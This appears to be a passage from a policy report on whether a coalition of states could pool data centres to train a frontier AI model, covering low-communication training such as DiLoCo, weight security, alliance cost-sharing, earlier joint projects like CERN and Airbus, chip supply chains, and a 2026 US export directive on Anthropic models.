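Large developers already link their own data centre buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Meta has connected hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings in Ohio and used them to train its Muse Wonder model, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026). Google, Cisco and Marvell are building network equipment to link whole regions, but Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* notes that long distances still cause delays, even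 over optical fibre.

These examples show that distance is manageable when one company owns every site and can choose the chips and cables. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough electricity for it.

### Exchanging less often

The cheaper solution is low-communication training, in which the sites exchange data only rarely. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

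1. Every site starts with the same complete copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends only the difference.
4. A second update rule, called the outer optimizer, averages the differences and uses the average to change the starting copy. Every site then begins the next round from the result.

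For M sites, the averaged change is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_start − θ_m), where θ_m are the parameters at site m after its H steps. The simplest outer rule subtracts Δ from θ_start. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96, the differences are 0.10 and 0.04, so Δ is 0.07 and the new value is 0.93, the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo also uses momentum, adding part of the movement from earlier rounds. Parameters that the sites keep pushing the same way therefore move faster, and the resulting model is much better than with plain averaging.

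If the sites exchange their changes every 100 steps, the 160 seconds in the example average 1.6 seconds per step. With five seconds of computing per step, the chips would still wait about a quarter of the time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, removes most of this wait by sending the model in pieces while training continues. Sending four-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would cut the average from 1.6 to 0.4 seconds per step.

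Communicating less often produces a worse model for the same amount of compute, because each site trains without the others' corrections and the copies drift apart between exchanges. Douillard and colleagues found no loss with eight workers that communicated 500 times less than usual, but later experiments were less favourable. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) studies how DiLoCo behaves as models and the number of sites grow. From its tables, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5.

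Epoch AI extends this to 10,000 sites, where training would need six times as much compute. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that every eightfold increase in sites has the same effect. The estimate for eight sites is more relevant to a coalition and is within the range researchers have tested. By the same rule, two equal sites would need about 1.15 times as much compute as one, and seven would need about 1.46 times as much.

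### What decentralized runs have achieved

Small companies and volunteers have trained several models over the ordinary internet. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* reports that Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines in the United States, Europe and Asia. The machines used DiLoCo, with 100 steps between exchanges. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronized for 7 minutes, so communication took up about 16% of their time.

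Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained with a similar amount of compute at about the same time. This suggests the loss of quality was modest.

The largest model trained this way so far may be Covenant-72B, from March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion for Consilience, an earlier project by Nous Research. Anyone could contribute machines to Covenant-72B's training without approval. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that the model is competitive with models trained in single data centres, such as LLM360's K2. The developers made this comparison themselves, and the data-centre models they chose are far from the frontier.

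At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized training runs that Epoch AI had counted took about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. The compute in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will collect enough compute to reach the frontier this decade, because it expects the organizers to run out of willing participants. It thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have done a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could do about 3 × 10^27, enough for a frontier run.

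A coalition of states would have different problems from these volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own clusters and communities that train over the internet. A coalition would fall somewhere in between. It would have a handful of large sites, which would keep the loss from drift small, and it could pay for good links. But its machines would have many owners, who would have bought them for other purposes.

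### Work that splits more easily

Only pre-training requires the sites to merge their changes to the model. Most other work can be split into separate jobs, and final training runs use a minority of research compute.

Reinforcement learning is the most useful case, because it takes a growing share of training and is easy to divide. One central site updates the model while the others use copies of it to generate attempts at tasks. The attempts are text, so they are quick to send. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, take up 40 gigabytes and cross the 100-gigabit link in about three seconds. Sending out new parameters for the trillion-parameter model takes 160 seconds each time, but the other sites don't have to wait, because they can keep working with a copy that is two to five updates old.

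Prime Intellect tested this with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines in different places generated attempts for the model to learn from, and they supplied about four times as much compute as the machines that updated it. The company used a central cluster instead for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3. Epoch AI still thinks INTELLECT-3 prepares the way for larger decentralized runs, but the company's choice suggests that a developer prefers one big cluster when it can get one.

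Experiments are easy to spread across sites as long as each fits on one. The coalition would send different ideas to different centres and compare the results, which needs a common research plan but hardly any bandwidth. Serving users is just as easy to split up. Apertus, for example, runs on donated clusters. Abecassis and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a note that proposes pooling data centres across borders for pre-training and letting each run inference and specialized fine-tuning on its own.

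Europe's older public machines are weakest at generating attempts and serving users, so a coalition may gain less from dividing up this work than one would expect from the machines' H100-equivalents.

### Different chips and failing sites

Europe's public supercomputers use different types of chips. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Bristol is home to the world’s fastest university-based supercomputer*. According to Clubic's *La France veut devenir un leader mondial de l'IA*, France's next large machine, Alice Recoque, will use AMD chips. LUMI-AI in Finland will also use AMD chips.

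Mixing different types of chips matters less with DiLoCo than in an ordinary training run, because chips exchange gradients at every step only with others at the same site. The sites then exchange parameters in a common format, regardless of which chips each site uses.

American government laboratories have fine-tuned an existing model on chemistry tasks across four supercomputers with Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training a new model. According to APPFL (2025), which describes the software they used, the researchers had to cope with firewalls and separate job queues as well as different chips. Each centre starts a job when its own queue allows, so one site may be ready hours before another.

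Google has gone furthest in dealing with sites that run at different speeds or break down. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research lets each group of chips train without waiting for the others. A central program collects changes to the model once a minimum number of groups are ready, after a short grace period for latecomers, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. When a group comes back after a failure, it picks up the updates it missed and continues training.

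The Google team simulated the effect on very large clusters. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. An ordinary run on that cluster would do useful work with only 40% of its capacity, even if it could continue without the broken chips. Dividing the cluster into 16 independent groups would raise this to 86%. At 600,000 chips, eight groups would raise it from 69% to 94%.

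A leader can get the same protection by dividing a single campus into independent groups, so the advantage in the last comparison doesn't offset most of the loss from splitting a run across eight sites. The team also trained real models, with results comparable to ordinary training, but on thousands of chips, far fewer than in the simulated clusters.

For a coalition, the main benefit is that no member could stop the run by switching off its machines. If the synchronizer needs only five of seven sites, two can drop out because of a power cut or a change of government, and the run only slows down. The members would still have to agree on who hosts the synchronizer. If it failed, the sites could keep training, but their copies of the model would drift apart until somebody restarted it.

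### A copy of the weights at every site

A member government that leaves would also keep the latest weights (the model's parameters) on its own machines, because DiLoCo puts a complete copy of the model at every site.

Thieves benefit for the same reason, because they only need to break into the weakest site. If each of seven sites had an independent 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 30%. Every site in a shared run would therefore have to meet the security standard that the CFG design sets for the closed tier of a single laboratory. This would be difficult for Europe's AI factories, because their purpose is to admit researchers and start-ups from many countries.

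Tampering is a risk as well as theft. Abecassis and colleagues warn that whoever operates foreign compute could insert vulnerabilities or change how a model behaves. Their warning is about owners outside the coalition, but a compromised site inside it could do the same, because the other sites merge its changes into their own copies of the model. They add that better security hardware might one day reduce this risk.

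Engineers can split a model so that no site needs a complete copy. Pluralis Research has trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer by giving different layers to different machines. Models made of many specialized blocks, called experts, only some of which are active at a time, can instead be split by expert. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model whose developers divided the experts among 16 separate graphics cards over the internet. These were small tests, and splitting brings back the problem of dependence, because a site that leaves takes its part of the model with it unless another site has a spare copy.

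Even within one country, owners need a legal agreement before they can transfer model weights. The American nuclear weapons laboratories Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore all work for the same government department, yet they signed a memorandum on data management and weight transfers so that they could train a model together, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). Seven states would have to settle the same questions between governments, including whose courts could order a data centre to hand over its copy of the weights.

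None of this matters much if the members plan to publish the model anyway, as the Swiss did with Apertus. They can then use almost any site that can do the work.

### The French–British partnership and similar plans

The announcements about the partnership between the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol don't support Abecassis and colleagues' claim that it shows countries can already pool compute without giving up control of their data. According to the University of Bristol's *UK-France Summit*, the partners signed a letter of intent in July 2025 in which they agreed to assess new approaches, "including federated/distributed learning". The other activities listed were exchanges of staff and students, seminars, hackathons and shared advice on working with industry.

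The British government added £894,000 in May 2026. Its *Millions to benefit from Sci Tech deal between UK and France* describes the aim as giving researchers at both centres access to computing, and doesn't mention a jointly trained model. At $2 per chip-hour, the money would pay for all of Isambard-AI for less than five days, though the partners may well spend it on staff instead.

If the two centres do attempt a joint run, they will probably have to train across different chips, because Bristol uses Nvidia and Alice Recoque uses AMD. The run would still be a useful test, since the centres belong to different states and one is outside the EU.

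EuroHPC has approved more specific experiments. One project received 800,000 node-hours on the Finnish machine LUMI, starting in November 2025, to train a 32-billion-parameter model jointly with other European centres (EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept*). Over three months, that is about 365 servers running continuously. Another project aims to pre-train versions of the open models Llama and Mixtral on several of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers at once (EuroHPC JU's *Cross-Facility Federated Learning*). Both sources describe plans, not results.

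British and American fusion laboratories are at an even earlier stage. In September 2026 they signed a declaration of intent to explore linking a supercomputer in each country and training the same models on both, according to dpa-AFX's *British, US Fusion Supercomputers To Be Linked Across Atlantic* (2026).

### Which machines would speed up a run?

A machine is worth adding to a shared run only if it adds more compute than is lost to the extra drift. The table applies the rule of thumb from Epoch AI's estimate, under which each eightfold increase in sites divides useful compute by 1.5. It uses the leading training run of 2026, at about 575 million H100-hours, and assumes that the gigafactories reach full size and work only on the shared run.

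| Sites in the run | Total H100-equivalents | Equivalent at a single site | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large gigafactory | 100,000 | 100,000 | 240 days |
| The same, plus Isambard-AI | 105,000 | 92,000 | 260 days |
| The same, plus JUPITER | 124,000 | 108,000 | 221 days |
| Three large gigafactories | 300,000 | 242,000 | 99 days |
| All seven gigafactories | 600,000 | 411,000 | 58 days |

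By this estimate, adding Isambard-AI would slow the run, and adding JUPITER would speed it up by less than a tenth. A second site would need about 14,500 H100-equivalents to avoid slowing the run. The rule probably overestimates the harm from small sites, because it comes from experiments with sites of equal size, and a synchronizer can give a small site less weight. But the gain from a small site would be close to zero at best, and the team would have to secure and maintain another copy of the model.

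Linking three of the large gigafactories would cut the run from eight months to just over three months, even after the loss from drift. The four medium sites could meanwhile run the experiments, generate reinforcement-learning data and serve users. Adding them to the run would save another six weeks but leave no compute for the rest of the research.

Smaller public machines can help by taking over some of this other work, which frees the large sites for training. American-owned data centres in Europe could also serve users if the model is open. If it is closed, using them would mean giving its weights to companies the coalition is trying to balance.

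However, the capacity that a small machine frees at a large site has to come from somebody else. EuroHPC told reporters in August 2026 that it was already rejecting some applications for computing time because it couldn't meet demand (Reuters, *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*). LUMI-AI and other new systems should ease the shortage, but LUMI-AI won't be running before the second half of 2027.

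## Would the members keep paying and agree?

A pooled training run would require some governments to give up machines that their own researchers want, and all of them to keep paying a bill that grows every year. Each would gain if the project succeeded, but would gain more if the others paid for it.

### Ten members and one project

Suppose ten equal states can fund a project that produces 3 in benefits for every 1 they spend, split evenly among them. A state that pays 1 gets back 0.3 from its own payment, and the rest goes to the other nine. If all ten pay 1, each gets back 3 and is 2 better off. But if one state keeps its money while the other nine pay, it still gets 2.7, which leaves it 0.7 better off than if it had paid. A state gains the same 0.7 by not paying however many others pay. So without a binding agreement no state pays, and the project never starts, even though all ten would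 gain if they all paid.

A state pays voluntarily only if the return on the project, multiplied by its own share of the benefits, is more than 1. At a return of 3, two equal partners would each pay, since each gets back 1.5 for every 1 it pays. Three equal partners would be indifferent, and four or more would not pay.

Real alliances do somewhat better than this. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) assumed that each extra unit of defence is worth less than the one before, so even a state that pays alone may find the first units worth buying. They concluded that a small group of states will provide some of what it wants, but too little. Each member stops when one more unit costs more than it is worth to that member, though the group would do better to continue until the cost exceeds the unit's combined worth to all members.

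European governments have paid for shared supercomputers and promised a joint laboratory, but the proposals call for many times more. This doesn't prove free-riding, because governments that don't want a frontier model would behave the same way.

The theory applies to goods that the payers can't keep from others, or that one more user doesn't use up. A trained model meets the second condition, because copying it costs almost nothing. The members can still withhold the model from outsiders or charge for access, but they can't easily charge for its effect on the leader. If the model pushed American developers to cut prices or offer safer contracts, countries that had paid nothing would benefit too.

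### Why the largest members pay most

One of the ten states could instead receive 40% of the benefits, with the rest divided equally among the other nine. The large state would then get back 1.2 for every 1 it spends, so it would pay even if no other state joined it. Each small state would get back 0.2 for every 1 it spends, so it would pay nothing.

Olson and Zeckhauser looked for this pattern among 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the 14, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which is moderate and only just statistically significant. The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7%. Portugal was using its army to suppress an independence movement in Angola, so it had its own reasons to spend.

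Small members have a strong bargaining position. A large member would hurt itself most if it stopped paying, because it values the project most, and threatening to stop could win it only a modest extra payment from a small ally. If the states sign a treaty before they settle how to share the costs, the large members also can no longer threaten to leave the others out.

In a European coalition, Germany and France would probably pay most of the cost. That could still be worth it for them, as it was for the large state in the example, but a German finance minister would have to explain it to voters. Olson and Zeckhauser thought appeals to fairness wouldn't help, because it is in small members' interest to pay little, so they recommended changing the incentives.

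### Fixed shares of an open bill

The proposed binding agreement sets the percentage that each member pays of every additional unit of spending. If the ten equal states vote on spending another 1 and each must pay a tenth of it, each pays 0.1 and gains 0.3, so they all vote yes.

NATO already paid for its shared depots and pipelines this way. In 1960, Norway contributed about seven times as large a share of its national income to them as the United States did, although its military budget took less than half as large a share. Local benefits may also explain this difference, because the facilities were in Europe, became the property of the host countries and earned them foreign currency. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the cost-sharing rule mattered more than these benefits, but their data can't separate the two effects.

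They also cite a proposal by the economist Thomas Schelling to fix each country's share and leave the total open. That would suit an AI project because the cost of staying near the frontier rises every year. Members would only need to vote on each new total, whereas a treaty that fixed a sum of money would need renegotiating almost at once. But treasuries dislike open-ended promises and would want a cap, and once spending reached it, the members would have to renegotiate anyway.

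### What members can take home

A member also has a reason to pay if its contribution buys something that only it receives. In the ten-state example, that private benefit must be worth more than 0.7 for every 1 it pays. A data centre on its own territory, jobs, contracts for its companies or guaranteed use of the model might be enough. EuroHPC uses this incentive in its gigafactory tender by asking each government to pledge money for a site at home.

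Abecassis and colleagues' plan to scale access to contributions also turns much of the shared benefit into a private one, because a state that pays half as much gets half the rights. But the plan is easier to apply to computing time than to the model itself, because a ministry either has a model that finds security flaws in its software or doesn't, and the other members would be safer if it did.

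Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, writing in the Taipei Times, describe a different private benefit. They propose an "Airbus for AI", a joint public-private laboratory that would pre-train a family of base models. Developers such as Mistral and Cohere could then move up to 70% of their pre-training money into specialized models and products. But Taylor and Tan want to give the base models away, so a developer in a country that had paid nothing would save as much. A member would need some other reason to pay, such as a say in which languages and skills the models cover.

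Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that a little suspicion among allies can strengthen an alliance, because members who worry about each other arm against each other as well as against the common enemy. Similarly, Canada and Germany might put more into a joint AI project if each also wanted its own industry to come out ahead. But each would then push for the project that suits its industry.

### Leaving it to somebody else

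In international politics, buck-passing means leaving the balancing to others. Coalition members can pass the buck to each other, as in the example, or to outsiders. Google and Meta already have enough compute to keep OpenAI or Anthropic from getting far ahead, so a government may reasonably ask what its own billions would add.

In *Unanswered Threats* (2004), the political scientist Randall Schweller describes "underbalancing", in which a state responds too weakly to "a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor" even though its own efforts are essential to stopping it (definition quoted in Stangler's review of the book). He thinks this is most likely in fragmented states whose leaders are constrained by domestic politics.

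Schweller's book *Unanswered Threats* traces underbalancing to four domestic conditions: whether leaders agree about the threat, whether they are united in general, whether society holds together, and how vulnerable the government is. Its cases include Britain and France between the world wars.

The theory fits AI only in part. The leading developers are companies that sell to the followers, and their home state is a military ally of most followers, so "unappeasable aggressor" is the wrong description for now. Most middle powers are also too small for their efforts to be essential. But the domestic conditions it describes resemble the sceptical cabinets and hostile voters that Leicht expects. A good contract can stop a member from free-riding on a project it believes in, but it can't get a divided cabinet to agree that there is a threat.

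Fear can keep members contributing for a while. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a state under extreme threat doesn't cut its own effort when allies do more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces arrived in large numbers. The US order that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 was a much smaller scare, and Leicht expects the initial motivation for a joint project to fade. If he is right, governments should commit the money while they are still alarmed.

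### Firms have more reasons to hold back

States in an alliance usually want more members, because each new one adds to the common effort. Olson and Zeckhauser contrast this with firms in a concentrated market, each of which would gain if a competitor went bankrupt. Mistral and Cohere both sell to governments and to companies that want to keep control of their data, so each might rather see the other fail than share a cluster with it.

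This problem is worse because AI developers rely on trade secrets rather than patents. A patent holder can license an invention and still sue anyone else who uses it, but a developer that shows its training recipe to a partner can't take the knowledge back if they fall out. Two firms avoid this problem when they share a data centre for separate jobs, but not when they share a training run.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle for followers than for leaders. The EU generally exempts joint research by competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25%. Small developers would easily meet that limit, but Google and Meta might not. In the United States, a 1984 law protects registered research ventures from the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can otherwise win. Neither rule lets the partners fix prices or divide up customers.

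The American chip consortium SEMATECH shows how rivals can cooperate despite distrust. Fourteen chip makers founded it in 1987 because Japanese competitors were overtaking them. They first meant to develop manufacturing processes together but were reluctant to share their best methods, so SEMATECH shifted to improving the machines that all of them bought from outside suppliers. AI developers behind the leader could similarly cooperate on inputs such as cleaned data, expert labelling and bulk orders of chips, which don't reveal what makes one developer's model better than another's.

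Juijn and colleagues want a public laboratory to put trustworthiness first. They see a further conflict when companies join, because a company that has invested in the laboratory may want to release products sooner.

### Six earlier projects

Advocates of pooling often cite CERN and Airbus. The experimental fusion reactor ITER, the European satellite navigation system Galileo, SEMATECH and Gaia-X are other joint projects worth comparing.

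| Project | Start | First result | Cost against plan | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Treaty in force in 1954 | First accelerator in 1957 | A 2001 review put its later Large Hadron Collider about 18% over budget | One vote per state, with a two-thirds majority for budgets |
| Airbus | Government agreement in 1967, company in 1970 | First flight in 1972, airline service in 1974 | No agreed figure; governments lent money for each new aircraft | Partner companies, according to their shares |
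| ITER | Treaty signed in 2006 | None yet; the 2024 plan has research starting in 2034 | From about €5 billion to over €20 billion | Seven members, by consensus on major questions |
| Galileo | Approved in 2002 | Public services in 2016, planned for 2008 | Taxpayers took over the share that private investors were to pay | EU governments by qualified majority, with the Commission in charge from 2007 |
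| SEMATECH | 1987 | Its target chip process, on American machines, in 1993 | Federal support lasted about nine years instead of five | Board of member companies |
| Gaia-X | Announced in 2019 | Standards and labels, but no shared cloud | No construction budget | Association of members with an elected board |

CERN comes closest to what Olson and Zeckhauser recommended. Its members pay according to national income, and a member can't quietly reduce its payment while the others keep paying. Spain left in 1969, and the laboratory continued without it until Spain returned in 1983.

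Airbus survived a much bigger loss when the British government, one of its three founders, pulled out in 1969, before the first aircraft was built. France and Germany continued, and the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to build the wings. Airbus then sold almost nothing for more than a year in the mid-1970s, but the governments kept paying.

ITER has one central organization, but its members contribute mostly components rather than cash. Each member orders its parts through its own agency, so the director in France can't simply move money from one part to another when something goes wrong. ITER is also the first machine of its kind and would probably have overrun under any form of management.

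Galileo stalled when its members tried to share the risk with industry. Eight companies were to build and run the system together, but they couldn't agree on how to divide the work and the financial risk. The Commission ended the talks in 2007 and paid for the satellites from the EU budget. Progress was still slow, but the project now had a single customer that could fund it.

Gaia-X never had an organization responsible for a product, and its members included the big American cloud companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce.

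The projects that delivered gave one organization the money and authority to build something specific. CERN and Airbus had this from early on, SEMATECH had it for a narrow task, and Galileo got it late. The number of members matters less than the theory suggests, since CERN started with twelve and Airbus with two. But these are only six well-known cases, and a common thread is easy to find once the outcomes are known. SEMATECH's contribution to the recovery of the American chip industry is disputed, because Japanese competitors had their own troubles in the 1990s.

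These fields moved slowly compared with AI. CERN's members could agree on one accelerator and wait for it to be built, and an accelerator still produces useful physics ten years after it opens. Airbus kept building its first model until 2007. A frontier AI model can fall behind within months. If the cost of the leading training run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, as Abecassis and colleagues project, a budget that covers the whole run this year will cover 42% of next year's and 17% of the one after that.

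An AI project would be easier than ITER in some respects. The coalition could buy standard chips and hire people who have already trained large models, whereas ITER's members have to make parts that nobody has made before. It could also start with a small model to see how the partnership works.

### What fair return costs

Many joint projects keep their members by promising them contracts in proportion to their contributions. The European Space Agency (ESA) calls this geographical return, and others call it fair return or *juste retour*. ESA divides a country's share of the contracts by its share of the funding. If Poland paid 8% of the budget and Polish companies won 6% of the work, its ratio would be 0.75. ESA aims for a ratio close to 1 and steers later contracts towards countries that fall short.

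The rule gives members a private benefit in Olson and Zeckhauser's sense, and it makes a vote for the budget much easier to defend at home. But the agency can't always choose the best or cheapest supplier, and countries end up with duplicate factories to keep their share of the work. At ITER, Europe and Japan both make large magnets of the same type, and companies in six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the machine because each of the six wanted to learn how.

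Airbus divided the work in a similar way, with wings from Britain and much of the fuselage from Germany. For its first three decades the partners were both its owners and its suppliers, so each had a reason to overstate the cost of its own parts. They moved to a single company in 2001 partly to end this. The division of work still caused problems a few years later, when German and French engineers used different versions of the same design software for the A380. The wiring didn't fit, which delayed deliveries by about two years.

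A coalition that applied fair return to compute would put a data centre in every member state. By the rule of thumb from Epoch AI's estimate, a training run spread over seven equal sites needs about 1.46 times as much compute as a run at one site. For the leading run of 2026, which cost $1.15 billion, using seven sites to satisfy members would add about $0.5 billion. Juijn and colleagues give a European language-model programme as an example of money spread too thinly. Its sixteen member states share less than €100 million, or about €6 million each.

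Staff are even harder to divide. Juijn and colleagues want a single talent hub, which only one city can host, because good researchers are scarce and learn from working next to each other.

A coalition can divide computing time among its members in exact proportion to what each government paid, without damaging the project. Users in Lisbon can run jobs on a machine in Finland, so the coalition could concentrate its training sites and compensate the other members with computing time. But ministers in those countries would have no new building to open, and the electricity jobs and tax revenue would still go to the host.

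### Money that a leaver cannot take back

None of these plans can rely on goodwill, because a member's reasons for staying may weaken while its bill grows. Leicht expects individual members to try to defect, partly because Washington could offer them something better. His main remedy is for members to hand over most of their funding, staff and access to infrastructure in advance, so that a defector can't take them back.

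In the ten-state example, suppose a member owes 1 and has already paid 0.6 that it can't recover. If it leaves, it saves the remaining 0.4 and loses 0.12 in benefits, so it gains 0.28. If it had paid nothing in advance, it would have gained 0.7. The advance payment leaves the others with enough money to continue and reduces the temptation to leave, but doesn't remove it.

Money is the only one of the three resources that members can fully hand over. A government can pay into a joint fund, but a data centre remains on its territory, under its laws and connected to its grid, and researchers can resign. Parliaments are reluctant to give up control over several years' spending at once, and a government that is nervous about joining will be even less willing to pay four years in advance. Leicht himself calls this remedy technically easy and politically difficult.

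The EU has borrowed jointly on a larger scale before, and Juijn and colleagues cite its pandemic recovery fund of more than €700 billion. Once the EU had raised that money, no single government could withdraw its share of the guarantee. But all 27 member states had to approve the borrowing first, and they did so during an emergency that was obvious to voters.

### Shares that a leaver forfeits

Leicht's second remedy is an equity stake that a government would lose by leaving. In the example, a stake worth more than 0.28 would keep the member that had already paid 0.6 from leaving.

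The penalty shrinks when the project does badly. If the laboratory is close to a frontier model, its shares are valuable and nobody wants to leave anyway. If it is two years late and far behind, the shares are worth little, and a new government will look for a way out. A fixed exit fee would avoid this, but a state that has lost faith in the project may refuse to pay it.

Members that left past projects have also been let back in. Britain rejoined Airbus through British Aerospace in 1979, Spain returned to CERN, and the United States left ITER's planning in the late 1990s and came back in 2003. The remaining members wanted the money and skills, so permanent exclusion wasn't a believable threat. Leicht would charge latecomers a higher price, which would also discourage states from waiting to see whether the project works. The coalition could make forfeiture more credible by giving a leaver's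 shares to the members that stay, since they would then profit from enforcing it.

Abecassis and colleagues propose no exit penalty. They point out that if AI progress stalls, the machines will still serve national priorities. That makes it easier to join, but also to leave, because a member can take its machines home and use them.

They also argue that a partnership of states with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold AI from others. This is attractive for countries outside the partnership, but it is a problem for a scheme that ties access to payment, because members that had trouble refusing outsiders would also find it hard to cut off a member that stopped paying.

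### A small core and independent managers

A coalition can also limit how many members have to agree. Leicht proposes a core of the EU, Canada and Australia, and would let other states buy guaranteed access without full voting rights. CFG suggests partly weighting votes by investment and requiring a weighted supermajority for major decisions, as the EU's investment bank and some of its joint undertakings do for some decisions. If votes were proportional to payments and decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, a member that paid 40% could block any decision. If nine other members split the rest equally, it could pass a decision with the support of any four of them.

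Weighted votes give large payers something in return for subsidizing the others. But Olson and Zeckhauser noticed that when some members of a military alliance trade influence for lower payments, its policy moves away from what those members want, so they value the alliance less and contribute even less. Weighted votes could therefore keep Germany in the pool while smaller members gradually leave.

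The small core is also larger than it looks. Leicht counts the EU as one participant, but its money would come from governments that disagree about debt, industrial policy and relations with Washington. It isn't obvious why Japan or South Korea, which he would like to attract later, would pay for a project in which they had no real say.

The remaining remedy is to keep governments out of daily management. CFG's model is ESA, where member states set the strategy and a director general runs the organization. In CFG's design, governments would choose the executive director, who would pick the rest of the leadership team and report to the governments every quarter. CFG warns that if countries controlled funding for individual programmes, they might favour their own industries. It also wants the members to agree in advance on what would trigger tighter security or more oversight, so they don't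 have to negotiate the rules during a crisis.

In Leicht's plan, project czars with their own expert teams would explain the project to their governments and warn its managers when the project was about to cross a political red line. Abecassis and colleagues also recommend giving the appointed leaders autonomy and making decisions quickly, but they don't propose a voting rule. In his global version, Brundage leaves open what incentives members would have and how they would make decisions.

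Independent managers can put the data centres where electricity is cheap and hire the best applicants regardless of nationality, but each such decision takes away a contract or a site that a minister could have used to justify the budget at home. For thirty years, Airbus's managers in Toulouse ran the programme while the partners kept their shares of the work. This compromise cost money, but the partners stayed. A frontier AI project would have less room for such a compromise, because its competitors can move compute between teams without asking seven governments.

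## Could the leader's government stop or split the coalition?

The coalition would have to buy its chips from American companies, so the US government could halt the project by refusing export licences, even if every member kept paying. It could also withhold the AI models that the project's engineers would use, or offer individual members better terms if they left.

### Who controls each step in making a chip

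Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips a coalition would want, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC also packages them with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Most of this memory comes from South Korea. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

| Step | Main firms | Governments that could stop supply |
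|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD (United States) | United States |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan, and the United States through its rules on foreign-made chips |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | South Korea, United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Netherlands, and the United States where the machines use American technology |
| Wafers and chemicals | Mostly Japanese firms | Japan |

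The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to chips made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American software or equipment, as practically every advanced factory does. Brookings notes that similar rules cover some chipmaking machines built abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rewrote its chip rules but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

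The coalition would still face these rules if it designed its own chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that contract manufacturers now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US government recognizes the designer as approved or authorized. Designers from most allied countries, though not Israel, can qualify for authorization. A European designer could probably get its chips made, on conditions that Washington sets and can change. Brookings suggests supporting Samsung and the Japanese start-up Rapidus as alternative manufacturers. This would reduce dependence on Taiwan more than dependence on the United States, because their factories also use American equipment.

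### Almost three weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, it disabled both models for all customers, but its older models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

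The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. CNN identified Amazon as the company that found it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic argued that the demonstration revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

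Americans got access back first. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access for everyone else the next day.

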